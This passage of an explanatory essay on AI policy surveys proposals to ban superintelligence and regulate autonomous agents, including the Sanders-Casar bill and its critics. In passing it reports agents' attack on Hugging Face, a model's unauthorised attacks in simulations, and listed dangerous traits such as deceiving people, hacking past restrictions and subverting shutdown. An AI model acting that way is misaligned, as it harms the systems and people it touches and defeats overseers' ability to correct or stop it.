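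This proposal follows the argument for fearing general agents more closely than any law does, and it has the same weakness. A chatbot with broad knowledge has two of the three properties, and a user can supply much of the third with a short program that carries out the chatbot's commands. Inspectors would therefore have to examine how people use a model as well as what its developer sells. Aguirre's limits on computing power partly address this problem, because they apply before anyone has connected the model to anything.

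In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Bengio and Hinton signed it, as did Prince Harry, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who had advised Presidents Obama and Biden.

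The two proposals would treat some systems very differently. An agent that matched people at most tasks but did not surpass them would fall under Aguirre's strictest rules, while the statement would allow it. A superhuman oracle that only answered questions would have little autonomy, so it would face looser rules under Aguirre's scheme if it stayed within the computing limits. The statement describes superintelligence by performance alone, so it would forbid the oracle.

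Within three years, the same institute had asked for a halt at the level of GPT-4, for rules on autonomous general systems and for a ban on superintelligence. Part of the reason for the change is probably that hundreds of millions of people used later models and no catastrophe followed, which would have made a limit at GPT-4's level very hard to defend. A ban on superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet, takes away nothing that people already use, but it leaves open what to do about systems between GPT-4 and superintelligence.

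Legislators had to turn these ideas into definitions. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Josh Hawley introduced with Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme for advanced AI. According to Congress Docket, the bill counts a model as advanced above 10^26 operations and includes long-term autonomous operation in its definition of superintelligence. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI wrote an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills like this one, which do not come from the government, very rarely become law. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) connects the British and American efforts to a growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control.

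### The dispute of September 2026

The agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an example of what people feared. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described the bill as a sign that Sanders believed much tougher AI policy had an audience, even if the bill failed.

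Two other members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, focused on AI agents instead that day. Under their Stop Rogue AI Act, a federal standards agency would publish voluntary guidelines for organisations that use such agents (Common Dreams, 2026). The bill addresses autonomy, however intelligent the agent is. For example, its guidelines could cover agents built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without anyone having to decide whether that model counts as AGI, a question with no agreed answer. The evidence about Astra's hacking and its unauthorised attacks in simulations would be just as worrying either way.

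The following week, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic. Veiga reports that Coxon put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10 per cent and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Häggström had given about the same figure in 2021, but for a whole century. Both figures are personal estimates, and no widely accepted estimate exists for comparison.

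Veiga also reports that on 12 September Amodei said the industry needed to slow down. He warned that without more work on safeguards, a swarm of agents could gain control of the internet within a year, perhaps in as little as six months. He set out a plan for companies and governments to keep more capable models under responsible control. The next day, Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development, though he accepted that some regulation was necessary.

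Coxon and Amodei feared different systems. Coxon worried about a self-improving superintelligence, much like the one Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind in the 2000s. Amodei worried about a swarm of many agents that might need to be outstanding only at hacking. A swarm that took over the internet would still be far from controlling humanity permanently, but hospitals, banks and food suppliers would suffer badly. In 2016 Amodei had argued that researchers did not need extreme scenarios to study accidents. Ten years later he warned of an extreme scenario himself, a larger version of something that had already happened.

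### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced the full bill on 23 September. It gives two definitions of superintelligence, one as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the other as a system that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

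The first definition is about breadth and skill, so an oracle could meet it without taking an action. The second is about what a system could do to people, so an agent that was poor at many human tasks might meet it. A company would struggle to prove that a system did not meet the second definition, because there is no safe way to run a full test.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, was stricter. It proposed to ban systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Under most definitions, a system that only matches human performance across such a range is an AGI, so the proposal would have banned AGI too, although its title named only superintelligence.

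The bill would also pause work on any system that takes 10^25 or more operations to train. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The EU's presumption uses the same threshold, which GPT-4 probably exceeded. The temporary pause would therefore start at roughly the same level as the 2023 letter, although the permanent ban is aimed at a future machine.

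A third part of the bill concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. There are six, and they include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get round restrictions in order to hack into computers
- help with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive people
- modify the system's own functions

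The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* had also listed subverting shutdown commands among the dangerous abilities to be banned. The announcement quoted messages from the agents in the Hugging Face attack and mentioned people's use of AI to create new viruses. If those viruses were the bacteriophages described in *Science* that August, the announcement used a result from a narrow genome model to support a ban on superintelligence.

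The next table applies three of these tests to the kinds of systems discussed so far. The entries for the bill are one reading of the listed traits, since no court has interpreted them.

| System | General-purpose under the EU guidelines? | High in all three of Aguirre's properties? | Could it have a precursor trait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No | No | No |
| Genome model | Probably not | No | Perhaps, if it helps to design a biological weapon |
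| Leading chatbot without tools | Yes | No, because it has little autonomy | Yes, such as deceiving people |
| Leading coding agent | Yes | Close to it | Yes, such as hacking and speeding up AI research |

Del Schlangen objected in Reason in November 2026 that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the six traits, yet its sponsors had said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill mentions recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) once but does not define it. The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) puts them at up to 20 years in prison in some cases.

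That criticism of the wording is correct. The list also doesn't specify degrees for traits that vary in degree. A textbook-level answer about viruses helps a weapon designer slightly, while a model that replaces a rare expert helps a great deal, which is why Anthropic has two thresholds. Without such thresholds, prosecutors and courts would have to decide how much help is too much.

The sponsors went beyond superintelligence itself because it might be too late if the government could act only after a system had become able to disempower humanity. Nuclear agreements control enriched uranium as well as finished bombs for a similar reason. But inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, and no comparable measurement exists for deception. A list of precursors would work better if each entry came with a test and a threshold.

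Supporters and opponents disagreed about more than the bill's definitions. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but preferred a more measured approach. Some current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a member of OpenAI's safety staff. ITIF (2026), a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, argued that AI's benefits are already real while many of the worst risks are speculative, and that a ban would give China an advantage. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would take effect whether or not any are reached. Cappelletti gives the bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

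By November Casar was calling for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, and he thought some Republicans might support the bill. METR had by then estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with research. Such a bill would target one ability, whether or not a system was general or superintelligent. It would therefore address the exception that Bengio and colleagues made for a narrow system that builds a more capable successor. Legislators would still have to distinguish forbidden self-improvement from the ordinary use of AI to write code, which nearly every laboratory now depends on.

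### Does talk of AGI distract from present harms?

Critics have objected to this debate since 2023. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two others who wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper criticised the pause letter for focusing on imaginary minds and ignoring what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. In June 2023, *Nature* ran an editorial asking people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals called it a missed opportunity because it left out the workers and communities most affected by AI.

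The charge is partly a claim about psychology. If people have a limited supply of worry, a story about extinction should leave them less concerned about biased hiring programs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that either presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then answered questions about how much various AI risks concerned them.

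The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms. Every group was much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk. The experiments averaged 3,600 people each, so a large drop in concern about immediate harms would have been difficult to miss.

This is good evidence against the psychological version of the charge, at least for people who read a few headlines rather than years of news coverage. The experiments also measured what the public worries about, whereas many critics are more concerned with how politicians, editors and donors use their time and money, which are limited. A parliamentary committee that spends four of its ten hearings on superintelligence has six left for everything else, however worried its members are about discrimination.

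AI policy gives only weak support to the claim that concern about AGI drew lawmakers away from current harms. The EU's AI Act regulates hiring programs and credit scoring as well as systemic risk, and Biden's executive order covered discrimination and workers' rights as well as biological weapons. In 2023 the researcher Erich Grunewald looked at policy, search traffic and donations, and found little sign that attention to extinction had drawn support away from work on current harms. But nobody can know what lawmakers would have done if they had never heard of AGI, so a modest effect remains possible.

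Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether talk of AGI distracts people from other catastrophes. That distraction may be the more serious problem for a policy built around general systems. The Commission's rule of thumb leaves out a genome model because it does not generate language, and the 2025 statement on superintelligence would not restrict one either. A government could adopt both and still have no rule for the biological tools that most worry biosecurity experts.
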